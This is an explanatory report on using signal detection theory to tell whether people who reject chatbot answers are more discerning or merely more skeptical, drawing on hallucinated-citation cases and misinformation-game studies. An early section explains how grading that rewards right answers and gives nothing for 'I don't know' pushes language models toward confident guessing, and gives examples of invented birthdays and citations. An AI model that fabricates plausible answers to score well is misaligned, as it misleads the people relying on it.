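# Measuring how well people detect chatbot errors: discernment and blanket skepticism

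## Why counting caught errors does not measure detection

Chatbots are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language. Current ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what words come next. In a Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they searched for information with them (cited in McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

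Chatbot answers are fluent, but some are false. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact repeatedly asked several leading chatbots 22 questions over ten weeks, on topics from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were accurate. Others presented an outdated rule or figure as current, or stated a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere in the country.

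Someone who asks a chatbot a question must decide whether to accept each answer and act on it, or reject it. One way to study how well people decide is to show them false answers and count how many they reject. That count is easy to misread, because a person can reject more false answers without getting any better at telling them from true ones.

### False answers that look like true ones

Here, an answer counts as false when it is wrong on the point that matters to the person who asked, so falsehood depends partly on the question. If a chatbot states an English rule as if it covered the whole UK, the answer is false for someone in Scotland but still usable for someone in England. Similarly, a wrong page number doesn't make a reference false if it still leads the reader to the right article, but a reference to an article that doesn't exist is false.

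Some false answers are out of date or too general, and others are invented. Invented answers are usually called hallucinations, which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in a paper of the same name. In May 2025 they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

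Kalai and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others, and if the fact was rare or missing in its training text, it has little basis for an answer. Developers then grade their models on tests that give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess of 10 September (OpenAI's example) has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring, while "I don't know" has none. Training toward high scores therefore favors guessing. Developers have since reduced the problem, and the best result on a hallucination test by the independent tester Artificial Analysis is 4%, by Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) still found hallucination in state-of-the-art models.

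An invented birthday, such as "15 June", has the same form as a real one, so a user cannot tell from the date alone that it is false.

A fabricated citation can closely resemble a real one. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) examines one that an AI model produced during a 2025 study. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article on single-session interventions for mental health in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but Schleider has published research on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have published with her. The volume number fits the year, and the page range is plausible for the volume. The DOI, the identifier that publishers assign to each article, begins like the journal's real DOIs but does not link to anything.

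A quick check does not always expose an invented citation. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write six literature reviews, then traced every reference. The model had supplied DOIs for 33 of the invented references, and 21 of those DOIs opened a real article on an unrelated subject. A reader who clicked one of those links and checked only that a journal page loaded would have been reassured.

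Citations are convenient for research because their truth is seldom in dispute. As Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a cited work either exists or it does not. With most other answers, a researcher has to establish the right answer before asking whether anyone recognized it.

### The four outcomes

An answer is either true or false, and the user either accepts or rejects it, so each decision ends in one of four ways.

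| | User rejects the answer | User accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **The answer is false** | Hit | Miss (overreliance) |
| **The answer is true** | False alarm (underreliance) | Correct acceptance |

One dental paper was published with a false reference that its authors had missed. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, learned from an automatic notification that an article in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him, but he did not recognize the work. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the reference said it had appeared in *Nature*, which it never had. A co-author of the dental paper told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had helped find references, that the team had reviewed and verified them all, and that this corrupted one had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected it in March 2026.

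The same article also reports false alarms. *Nature*'s news team and a company called Grounded AI used a tool that looks for invalid references to screen more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65 and could not reach a conclusion about 13. In the remaining 22, the references pointed to genuine publications. An editor who rejected papers based only on the tool's results would have rejected those 22 along with the 65 that had invalid references.

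Researchers who study how people use automated advice call the two mistakes overreliance, which is following false advice, and underreliance, which is ignoring true advice.

In ordinary use, people don't explicitly mark a chatbot's answers as accepted or rejected. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of research on how users respond to hallucinations, notes that people usually consult a chatbot to get something done, such as choosing a product or finding out about a booking, rather than to grade its accuracy. Accepting an answer then means letting it shape what they do next. The review also separates three things that studies often run together: skepticism (recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking), verification (checking it against another source), and reliance (the answer's effect on the decision). People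 can doubt an answer and still use it, or reject one without having found anything wrong with it.

A hit shows that a person rejected a false answer, but not why. Someone who rejects an invented citation after searching the journal's archive and finding nothing scores a hit, and so does someone who rejects it because he never believes chatbots.

Distinguishing discernment from blanket skepticism requires both rows of the table, the one for false answers and the one for true answers. The two cells in a row always add up to the row's total. A user who rejects eight of ten false answers has accepted the other two, so counting the misses adds no information once the hits are known. Neither count shows how the user responds to true answers. If a researcher shows people only false answers, the row for true answers stays empty, and no later analysis of the data can fill it.

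### Better judges or only more suspicious

Suppose a researcher shows people twenty chatbot answers, ten true and ten false, and scores each person by how many false answers they reject. A participant who rejects all twenty gets a perfect score, but she has also rejected every true answer, so she has learned nothing. She could have done the same without reading any of the answers. Scoring people only on the true answers they accept has the same flaw, because someone who believed everything would get a perfect score.

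Hardly anyone rejects every answer, but milder versions of the problem are harder to see. Suppose a participant rejects five of ten false answers and two of ten true ones. She then reads a warning that chatbots make mistakes and judges ten false and ten true new answers of the same difficulty. This time she rejects eight of the false ones, so her count of caught errors has risen by 60%. Whether her judgment has improved also depends on how many true answers she now rejects, which the count leaves out.

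| | False answers rejected (of 10) | True answers rejected (of 10) | Right decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 5 | 2 | 13 |
| After, if she judges better | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| After, if she only doubts more | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If she still rejects only two true answers, she has become better at telling true answers from false ones. If she now rejects five, the warning has made her more likely to reject any answer, true or false. She catches three more errors but also rejects three more true answers, so she makes exactly as many right decisions as before. The count of caught errors is eight in both cases. It can even go up while her judgment gets worse. If she rejected six false answers and five true ones, she would catch one more error than at the start but make two fewer right decisions.

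Discernment is the ability to tell false answers from true ones, regardless of how readily a person rejects answers in general. Blanket skepticism is a greater readiness to reject all answers, with no improvement in discernment. When a warning, a lesson or a change in a chatbot's design leads people to reject more false answers, they may have become more discerning or only more skeptical.

Blanket skepticism can be useful. Catching three errors may well justify rejecting three correct answers if the errors were dangerous and the correct answers trivial, and the tradeoff also depends on the share of answers that are false. But people who have only become warier are no better at telling false answers from correct ones, and a teacher or designer who mistakes wariness for detection will be wrong about what the lesson or new design achieved.

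People may mistake counting caught errors for measuring detection because missed errors are more visible than true answers that were ignored. Blanchard and colleagues cite a Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website. They also cite court sanctions against lawyers who filed documents with fabricated citations, and a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. Someone who ignores a true answer looks the matter up again or goes without, which seldom leaves this kind of record. Because nearly all the visible harm comes from missed errors, people who design warnings are likely to aim for fewer misses and judge the warnings by the same standard, so a warning that makes people doubt everything will pass.

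### Where the method came from

Signal detection theory, the method for separating discernment from blanket skepticism, is about seventy years older than ChatGPT and began with a similar problem. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes how early radar sets in the Second World War showed briefly glowing dots on a screen. Many things could cause a dot, and the operator had to decide which dots mattered. An operator who reported an aircraft at every dot would never miss one, but those reports wouldn't help anyone tell aircraft from other causes.

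According to Acoustics Today (2021), the theory took shape in the 1950s in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal signal detectors. Spike Tanner applied the ideas to psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli give rise to sensations. He, John Swets and David Green developed them into a general account of how people detect faint sounds and other stimuli. The Association for Psychological Science's profile *John Swets* credits Swets with making the theory a central tool in perception research and later in medical diagnosis, where he and his colleagues wrote computer programs to help doctors read X-ray images.

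Psychologists who study memory needed signal detection theory because people can score well on a recognition test just by saying yes. If people see 25 faces and are later asked whether each of the same 25 appeared before, someone who says yes every time gets a perfect score and may remember none of them. Researchers therefore mix in new faces, for which yes is the wrong answer. Misinformation researchers similarly ask people to judge true headlines along with false ones. In each of these fields, the theory gives one measure of how well a person tells the two kinds of item apart, usually d' (pronounced "d-prime"), and another, the criterion, of how readily the person gives one response over the other.

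For a radar operator, a hit was an aircraft correctly reported. With chatbots, the thing to detect is a false answer, so a hit means rejecting a false answer and a false alarm means rejecting a true one. Some researchers use the opposite convention, in which the thing to detect is a true answer, a hit means accepting a true answer, and a false alarm means accepting a false one. Both conventions describe the same four cells, so figures can be converted between them without losing information. This report converts figures from studies that use the opposite labels.

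## How signal detection theory separates discernment from response bias

Signal detection theory treats a person's doubt as a quantity that varies from answer to answer. An invented birthday may cause hardly any doubt, while a true but surprising fact may cause a lot. If the person can tell true answers from false ones to some degree, the false ones cause more doubt on average. The person rejects an answer when the doubt exceeds a certain level, called the criterion, and otherwise accepts it.

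Discernment then depends on how much more doubt false answers cause than true ones. Response bias depends on where the person sets the criterion.

### Two overlapping curves

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard version of the model. It assumes that doubt follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, for both true and false answers, and that the two curves have the same width (standard deviation). The curve for false answers is centered on a higher level of doubt. Nobody can observe doubt directly, so its unit is arbitrary, and it is convenient to set the average for true answers at zero and measure in standard deviations.

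The criterion is a point on this scale. The area under the false-answer curve to the right of the criterion is the hit rate, H, the proportion of false answers the person rejects. The area under the true-answer curve to the right of the criterion is the false alarm rate, F, the proportion of true answers the person rejects. If the person lowers the criterion, both rates go up because more of each curve lies to its right. The person can reject more false answers without rejecting more true ones only if the curves overlap less, which requires noticing something that distinguishes false answers from true ones.

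A low hit rate can therefore have two causes, which call for different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Usually this happens because their criterion has moved, and the remedies for that would fail if they had become worse at seeing faults. Radiologists in the 1940s found that they classified the same X-ray differently, partly because they used different criteria. They later learned to screen all the images with a low criterion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a high criterion.

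### Calculating d' and c

Researchers observe only the two rates, so they have to work backward to the positions of the curves and the criterion. For this they use the function z, which turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve. z(p) is the point that has a proportion p of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the mean. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.1) is −1.28 and z(0.9) is 1.28. (In Excel the function is NORM.S.INV.) The two measures are:

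d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

d' is the distance between the centers of the two curves. It is zero when a person cannot tell false answers from true ones. c is the distance from the criterion to the midpoint between the two centers. It is positive when the person is reluctant to reject answers and negative when the person rejects them readily.

Suppose a group of chatbot users, similar enough to treat as one person, reject 40% of false answers and 10% of true ones. Since z(0.40) is −0.253 and z(0.10) is −1.282, discernment (d') is about 1.03 and response bias (c) is about 0.77. The average false answer causes about one standard deviation more doubt than the average true one, but the users need a good deal of doubt before they reject an answer.

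After the users read a warning that chatbots make mistakes, they reject 60% of false answers and 22% of true ones. z(0.60) is 0.253 and z(0.22) is −0.772, so d' is still about 1.03, while c has dropped to about 0.26. The table compares this result with one in which the users reject 60% of false answers but still only 10% of true ones.

| | False answers rejected (H) | True answers rejected (F) | H − F | d' | c |
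|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| After, if users only reject more readily | 60% | 22% | 38 points | 1.03 | 0.26 |
| After, if users discern better | 60% | 10% | 50 points | 1.53 | 0.51 |

In the second row, the gap between the rates is eight points wider, although discernment has not changed. The warning lowered the criterion by half a standard deviation. That shift covers 20% of the answers on the false-answer curve, where the criterion moved through the thick middle, but only 12% on the true-answer curve, where it moved through the thinner tail. If the criterion keeps falling, the gap grows until the criterion reaches the midpoint between the curves, then shrinks. When users reject 90% of false answers and 60% of true ones, the gap is back to 30 points and d' is still 1.03.

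The eight points are real. If half the answers are false, the users now make the right decision 69% of the time, up from 65%. But they improved by shifting their criterion to suit that mix of answers better, not by learning what false answers look like. If fewer answers were false, the same shift could make their decisions worse.

In the third row, c also falls, from 0.77 to 0.51, even though the users reject no more true answers than before. c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which moved when the false-answer curve moved to the right. A drop in c alone therefore does not show that people have become more willing to reject true answers, so it helps to report the two rates alongside d' and c.

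Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, also caution that a researcher cannot tell from c alone why people reject more answers after a warning. The warning may lead people to demand less doubt before they reject an answer, or it may make every answer, true or false, seem more doubtful, which moves both curves to the right while the criterion stays where it was. The rates are the same either way, and so are d' and c. The difference is unimportant for telling blanket skepticism from discernment.

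*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) shows why both measures are useful. It tested whether training helps analysts tell AI-generated images from real photographs. The training used 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, so the analysts might simply have learned to answer "AI" more often. After the training, d' was higher by 0.36, a statistically significant gain. The criterion moved slightly toward answering "AI" (c fell by 0.12), but a change of that size could easily be due to chance. The analysts became better at telling the images apart, but they may also have become a little more suspicious.

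Some studies of AI advice, such as *Beyond AI advice* (2026), use the opposite labels, in which a hit is accepting correct advice. Because z(1 − p) equals −z(p), switching labels leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c. For example, the users before the warning have a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 60% under those labels. Their d' is still 1.03, but their c is −0.77 instead of 0.77.

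### ROC curves and confidence ratings

A hit rate and a false alarm rate together describe a person's behavior at one criterion. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots every pair of rates that a person with a given level of discernment could produce by moving the criterion, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The curve runs from the bottom left, where the person rejects nothing, to the top right, where the person rejects everything. For someone with no discernment, the curve is a straight diagonal. The better the discernment, the more it bows toward the top left corner, where a person would reject all false answers and no true ones.

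Users before the warning (10% false alarms and 40% hits) and after it (22% and 60%) fall on the same ROC curve. Users who learned to discern (10% and 60%) fall on a higher one.

A researcher can find several points on a person's curve by asking for confidence ratings instead of a yes or no. Suppose that, before the warning, the users rate each answer from 1 (surely true) to 4 (surely false). Each boundary between adjacent ratings works as a separate criterion. Counting only the 4s as rejections gives one pair of rates, counting the 3s and 4s gives another, and counting the 2s, 3s and 4s gives a third.

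| Rating | False answers given this rating | True answers given this rating | False answers rated this high or higher (H) | True answers rated this high or higher (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, surely false | 40% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 3, probably false | 20% | 12% | 60% | 22% |
| 2, probably true | 30% | 38% | 90% | 60% |
| 1, surely true | 10% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes discernment in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. The simplest way to calculate it is to join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the trapezoids beneath them, which gives 0.745 in this example. This method slightly underestimates the area because the straight lines run below the curve. Fitting a smooth curve based on normal distributions gives 0.77.

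An AUC of 0.77 means that people will doubt a randomly chosen false answer more than a randomly chosen true one 77% of the time. A researcher can test this directly by showing people the two answers side by side and asking which one is false. Because people compare the answers with each other, they need no criterion, and the percentage they get right is a fair measure of discernment. But this test cannot measure response bias, which researchers studying warnings also need to measure.

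### When the curves have different widths

d' is independent of the criterion only if both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal width particularly doubtful. With chatbot answers there is an obvious way it could fail. Some false answers are absurd and others are indistinguishable from true ones, so the doubt they cause may well vary more than the doubt about true answers does.

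A difference in spread can change the conclusion about the warning. Suppose doubt about false answers is 1.5 times as spread out as doubt about true ones. If the warning only lowered the criterion until users rejected 22% of true answers, their rejection of false answers would rise from 40% to just 53%. The formula for d' would then give 0.86, down from 1.03, even though their discernment had not changed. If users instead rejected 60% of false answers, as in the example, the warning would have improved their discernment. But if doubt about false answers were only two thirds as spread out as doubt about true ones, lowering the criterion by the same amount would raise rejection of false answers to 70%, so a result of 60% would mean the warning had reduced discernment.

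Plain accept-or-reject decisions give no way to find out which of these is right. Confidence ratings do. If a researcher plots z(H) against z(F) for each boundary between ratings, normal distributions produce a straight line. Its slope is the width of the true-answer curve divided by the width of the false-answer curve, so a slope of 1 means equal widths, and a slope of about 0.67 means that false answers are one and a half times as spread out. The line also gives the area under the smooth ROC curve:

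A<sub>z</sub> = Φ(intercept / √(1 + slope²))

Φ reverses z, turning a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. In the four-point example, the intercept is 1.03 and the slope is 1, which gives the 0.77 above. This measure does not require equal widths, and Stanislaw and Todorov prefer it when a study has collected ratings.

### Measures that claim to make no assumptions

Many researchers have only one pair of rates per person but don't want to assume normal curves. A common choice is A', which estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single point, together with B'' for response bias. When H is at least as large as F, the formulas are:

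A' = ½ + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / [4H(1 − F)]

B'' = [H(1 − H) − F(1 − F)] / [H(1 − H) + F(1 − F)]

A' runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. In the running example, it is 0.77 before the warning and 0.78 after it, compared with 0.85 for the users who learned to discern. A' therefore leads to nearly the same conclusion as d'.

Macmillan and Creelman's *Triangles in ROC space* (1996) examined a random sample of 40 of the 403 articles that cited the papers behind A' and B''. Of the 28 that applied the measures to data, 25 justified the choice by saying that the measures were nonparametric or made no assumptions about distributions. Macmillan and Creelman showed that this is mistaken, because the formulas imply distributions even though their inventors mentioned none. B'' amounts to a bias measure for logistic distributions, which are bell-shaped like normal ones. A' behaves like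 a measure based on logistic distributions when discernment is low. When discernment is high, it behaves like one based on rectangular distributions, which real ROC data do not support.

The bias measures can also disagree. B'' falls from 0.45 before the warning to 0.17 after it, in line with c. But for the users who learned to discern, B'' stays at 0.45, while c falls from 0.77 to 0.51. Misinformation researchers often use the variant B''<sub>D</sub>, which is [(1 − H)(1 − F) − HF] / [(1 − H)(1 − F) + HF]. It gives 0.86, 0.41 and 0.71 for the three cases, and Macmillan and Creelman trace it to the logistic model too. They recommend the area under a full ROC curve, even though it takes more data.

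### Why differences between average ratings can mislead

Researchers who collect ratings often measure discernment without an ROC curve, using the difference between each person's average rating of true items and average rating of false items. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, argue that this difference depends on both discernment and how people use the rating scale.

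Higham ran into the problem when he moved from Canada, where an average student essay got about 70%, to the United Kingdom, where 70% is a first-class mark. He marked his first British essays too generously and had to mark them again, aiming for an average of about 62%. His opinion of the essays had not changed, but he now required more of an essay before he gave it a high mark.

A change like this can affect true and false items differently, so it does not always cancel out in the subtraction. On the four-point scale, the average rating before the warning is 2.90 for false answers and 1.92 for true ones. Suppose that after the warning, users doubt each answer exactly as much as before but are more willing to use the ends of the scale.

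| | Rated 4 | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, before | 40% | 20% | 30% | 10% | 2.90 |
| True answers, before | 10% | 12% | 38% | 40% | 1.92 |
| False answers, after | 60% | 10% | 8% | 22% | 3.08 |
| True answers, after | 22% | 8% | 10% | 60% | 1.92 |

The average rating for false answers has gone up and the average for true answers is unchanged, even though both sets of ratings come from the same two curves, with d' at about 1.03. A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the warning did what a good warning should do, making people more suspicious of false answers without reducing their trust in true ones. The AUC calculated from trapezoids falls slightly, from 0.745 to 0.726, whereas better discernment would raise it.

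On a scale that starts at 1, an average rating is 1 plus the proportion of answers rated 2 or higher, plus the proportion rated 3 or higher, and so on. The difference between the two averages is therefore the sum of the gaps H − F at each boundary. Before the warning, the gaps are 30, 38 and 30 percentage points, which add up to 0.98 on the rating scale. Afterward they are 38, 40 and 38 percentage points, which add up to 1.16. Each gap depends on where its criterion lies, so the difference between the averages does too.

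Higham and colleagues found a larger effect with a seven-point scale. They modeled true and fake news items one standard deviation apart and varied only the criteria. The average ratings of true and fake items differed by 0.997 when people used the whole scale evenly, by 1.184 when they demanded more evidence of truth for every rating, and by 2.180 when they gave mostly 1s and 7s. AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three cases. These model calculations show that the error is possible, but not how often it happens. The article identifies one published case of the error, in a study of a game that teaches people to recognize fake news.

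### The case for simpler scores

Some researchers still defend difference scores. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023), in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work*, were mainly concerned about studies that test people only on false content. They recommend including true content and using the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones as the main outcome. They then suggest looking at the two averages separately to see whether a change came from false items, true items or both.

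Readers understand a difference score, such as "a gap of 38 points", more easily than "a d' of 1.03". Researchers can calculate it even when someone has rejected every false item, and can use it in an ordinary regression that allows for differences between people and between headlines. It also more closely reflects how much true and false content people believe. Plain subtraction gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, but Guay and colleagues say researchers can choose other weights if they state them in advance.

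In many data sets, the choice of score makes little difference to how people rank. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results* reanalyzed 14 experiments in which 2,349 people from five countries made 32,776 judgments about whether someone was lying. The percentage of correct judgments and the signal detection measure of sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. But the two measures could lead to different descriptions of the same people, who could look poor at detecting lies in absolute terms and still be clearly better than chance.

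That correlation is less reassuring for studies of warnings. Two measures can rank people almost identically when most people have similar criteria, but still give different results for a treatment that shifts everyone's criterion, as a warning very likely does.

The simple score, H − F, also depends on a theoretical model. Macmillan and Creelman point out that the percentage of correct decisions, which rises and falls with H − F when half the items are false, corresponds to a model with rectangular distributions. In that model, users who lowered their criterion until they rejected 22% of true answers would go from rejecting 40% of false answers to 52%. Anything above 52% counts as better discernment, which is why the warning raises the simple score by eight points. A study that reports H and F separately lets readers calculate either measure. If H − F grows while d' stays the same, the improvement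 may well be a shift in the criterion.

### Few answers per person

Chatbot users in an experiment may judge only ten or twenty answers each, and d' is unstable with so few. A user who rejects four of ten false answers and one of ten true ones has a d' of 1.03. If she rejects one more true answer, her d' drops to 0.59.

Small numbers of answers can also produce rates of exactly 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. If a person rejects all ten false answers and two of ten true ones, the formula gives no usable d'. The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to both the hit count and the false alarm count, and 1 to both the number of false answers and the number of true answers. The hit rate becomes 10.5/11 and the false alarm rate 2.5/11, which gives a d' of 2.44. Its advocates apply the correction to every participant, even those without extreme rates. A more common method changes only the extreme rates,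 replacing 0 with 0.5/n and 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of answers of that kind. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this method gives biased estimates and may work less well than the log-linear correction.

No correction can recover information that the test did not collect. If the same person had rejected all of 100 false answers and 20 of 100 true ones, the raw rates would be the same, but the log-linear correction would give a d' of 3.41. When many participants have rejection rates of 0 or 100%, their d' depends heavily on the number of answers they judged, so it is better to use more answers or harder ones.

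### Pooled data and a small set of answers

Researchers can work around small numbers by pooling everyone's decisions and calculating a single d' for the group. Stanislaw and Todorov advise doing this only when people have similar discernment and similar criteria. Suppose a trusting user rejects 27% of false answers and 5% of true ones, while a wary user rejects 95% and 73%. Each has a d' of about 1.03. Pooling their decisions gives rejection rates of 61% for false answers and 39% for true ones, and a d' of only 0.56.

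Pooling can even create an apparent improvement. If a warning makes the trusting user exactly as wary as the other one, both will reject 95% of false answers and 73% of true ones. The pooled d' then rises from 0.56 to 1.03, although neither user has become any better at telling false answers from true ones.

The answers also differ, since some false ones fool nearly everyone and others fool nobody. Pratte and Rouder (2011), writing about memory experiments, note that people and items both vary substantially, and that averaging over them would be justified if they did not. Averaging over items can distort d' in the same way as averaging over people.

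A small set of items also limits how far a study's results generalize. In one study that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed, 13,564 people rated the same five news items, three fake and two true. If the analysis treats the items as fixed, allowing for chance differences between people but not between items, a highly significant result may apply only to those five items.

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, recommend mixed models, which analyze every decision without averaging first. A basic mixed model predicts z of the probability that a person rejects an answer. The increase in z when the answer is false is d', and the overall level gives the criterion. The model lets both vary from person to person and allows some answers to cause more doubt than others. It also moves the estimates for people with few decisions toward the group average, so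 one unusual decision has less influence. Researchers still need a reasonable number of different answers, because three false ones reveal very little about how much false answers vary.

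## What misinformation research found when it separated the two

Psychologists have tried to help people recognize false news with methods such as games, videos, warnings and lists of tips. They often judged a method by how much less people believed false headlines afterward. When other researchers checked how the same people had rated true headlines, some of the best-known methods seemed to have produced blanket skepticism instead of discernment. Supporters of those methods have replied with a larger analysis that suggests they do improve discernment, and the question is still open.

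### Adding true headlines

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham credit Batailler and colleagues (2022) with the first use of signal detection theory to study how people identify fake news. Batailler and colleagues calculated d' and c from the data of two earlier studies in which researchers had asked about both true and false headlines.

Some researchers did not ask people to rate true news, and others made little use of the ratings they collected. Among the papers on misinformation games that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham examined, one left the ratings of true news out of its main analysis and another did not report them. In a third project, the researchers tested an extra false headline on 885 players but gave them no true one.

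The omission matters because disbelieving the truth can do more harm than believing a falsehood. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham compare rejecting sound evidence that COVID-19 vaccines work, which leads people to refuse vaccines, with believing that 5G towers cause the disease, which has led people to vandalize towers.

In 2023, Guay and colleagues advised researchers to test both kinds of content, but not all have done so. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), covers 40 studies from 2020 to 2024, with 85,373 participants. Its only two outcomes are how credible people found misleading content and how likely they said they were to share it.

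### Games that teach people to make fake news

The main dispute is about psychological inoculation, an idea from the 1960s modeled on vaccination. The theory is that exposing people to a weakened form of a misleading argument should help them resist the full version later. Researchers also call it prebunking because the treatment comes before the misinformation.

Bad News is a free browser game in which the player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. To win, the player must use six techniques, including impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting opponents. A game takes about 15 minutes, and people have played it more than a million times. Go Viral! is a five-minute version about COVID-19 that teaches three techniques. The UK Cabinet Office and the World Health Organization support it.

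Roozenbeek and van der Linden published the first evaluation of the game Bad News in 2019. More than 14,000 players rated the reliability of the same five news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true items changed by at most 0.04. The result looked like better discernment, and later studies with similar findings made the game more popular.

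Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the data from this paper and four others, using AUC to measure discernment and B''<sub>D</sub> to measure response bias. Four of the experiments had a control group that played either Tetris or no game. The table shows the results for these four experiments, with B''<sub>D</sub> converted so that a lower value means participants rejected items more readily.

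| Experiment | Group | AUC before | AUC after | B''<sub>D</sub> before | B''<sub>D</sub> after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 2020 | 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | −0.07 | −0.24 |
| | 102 controls | 0.70 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Bad News, 2021, experiment 1 | 58 players | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.16 | −0.14 |
| | 60 controls | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Bad News, 2021, experiment 2 | 54 players | 0.74 | 0.77 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
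| | 56 controls | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| Go Viral!, 2021 | 151 players | 0.86 | 0.89 | −0.05 | −0.21 |
| | 235 controls | 0.84 | 0.86 | −0.08 | −0.11 |

In all four experiments, players became clearly more willing to reject news items, whether true or false. Their discernment improved significantly only with Go Viral!, and the control group in that experiment improved nearly as much without any lesson, probably because the items in the later test were easier to tell apart. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games had made people more suspicious of all news without making them better at telling true from false.

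The 2019 study was an exception, with AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.91 among players who rated every item. But the researchers had written the three false items themselves, while the two true items covered widely reported events. Many players rated the true items close to the maximum before playing, which made it hard to see how the game affected belief in true news.

This can make general doubt look like discernment. Suppose a player rates both true items, which are famous events, 7 and the three false items 7, 4 and 2. Among the six possible pairs of a true and a false item, the false item is rated lower in four and tied in two. A tie counts as half, so her AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. After the game, she is slightly more doubtful about everything that isn't common knowledge. She now rates the false items 6, 3 and 1 but still rates both true items 7. Her AUC rises to 1, although she may have learned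 nothing about what false news looks like. She would also have rated less familiar true items a point lower.

### A second look at the Indian result

In one other study of Bad News, the improvement in discernment held up in the reanalysis. Iyengar and colleagues tested 1,002 adults from Indian universities on Indian headlines. The participants' discernment improved by 0.45 standard deviations, with no sign that the true headlines were too obvious. However, everyone rated one set of headlines before the game and a different set after it. If the second set was easier, people would have appeared to improve even if the game had no effect.

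Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the procedure with 150 Indian participants and the same headlines. This time about half the participants saw the two sets in the opposite order, a precaution called counterbalancing. Average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after. The data were about ten times as probable if the game had no effect on discernment as under the alternative tested, which agrees with the earlier reanalysis. But response bias did not shift significantly either, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that Bad News makes people more skeptical.

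Counterbalancing does not fully explain why the two studies differ. Seventy-four of the new participants saw the headlines in the same order as Iyengar's participants, and their discernment did not improve. If an easier second set had caused the original gain, it should have helped them too. In the new study, the headlines were also older, and the participants came from an online recruitment service instead of universities.

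The new study had enough people to detect an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations, but could easily have missed a much smaller one. Each test also had only two true headlines and six false ones, which makes twelve pairs of one true and one false headline. Reversing the ranking of a single pair would change a participant's AUC by 0.08, several times the average gain in most of these experiments.

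### The reply from inoculation researchers

*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discernment, and that people did not become more skeptical or more credulous overall. Sander van der Linden, one of the paper's authors, also co-wrote the first evaluation of Bad News.

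In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford describes the main graph from the inoculation analysis, which has one ROC curve for people who received the inoculation and another for people who did not. The inoculated group's curve is higher along its whole length. He praises the open data, open code and preregistration (an analysis plan the researchers published in advance), and says the analysis moved him back toward thinking that inoculation works.

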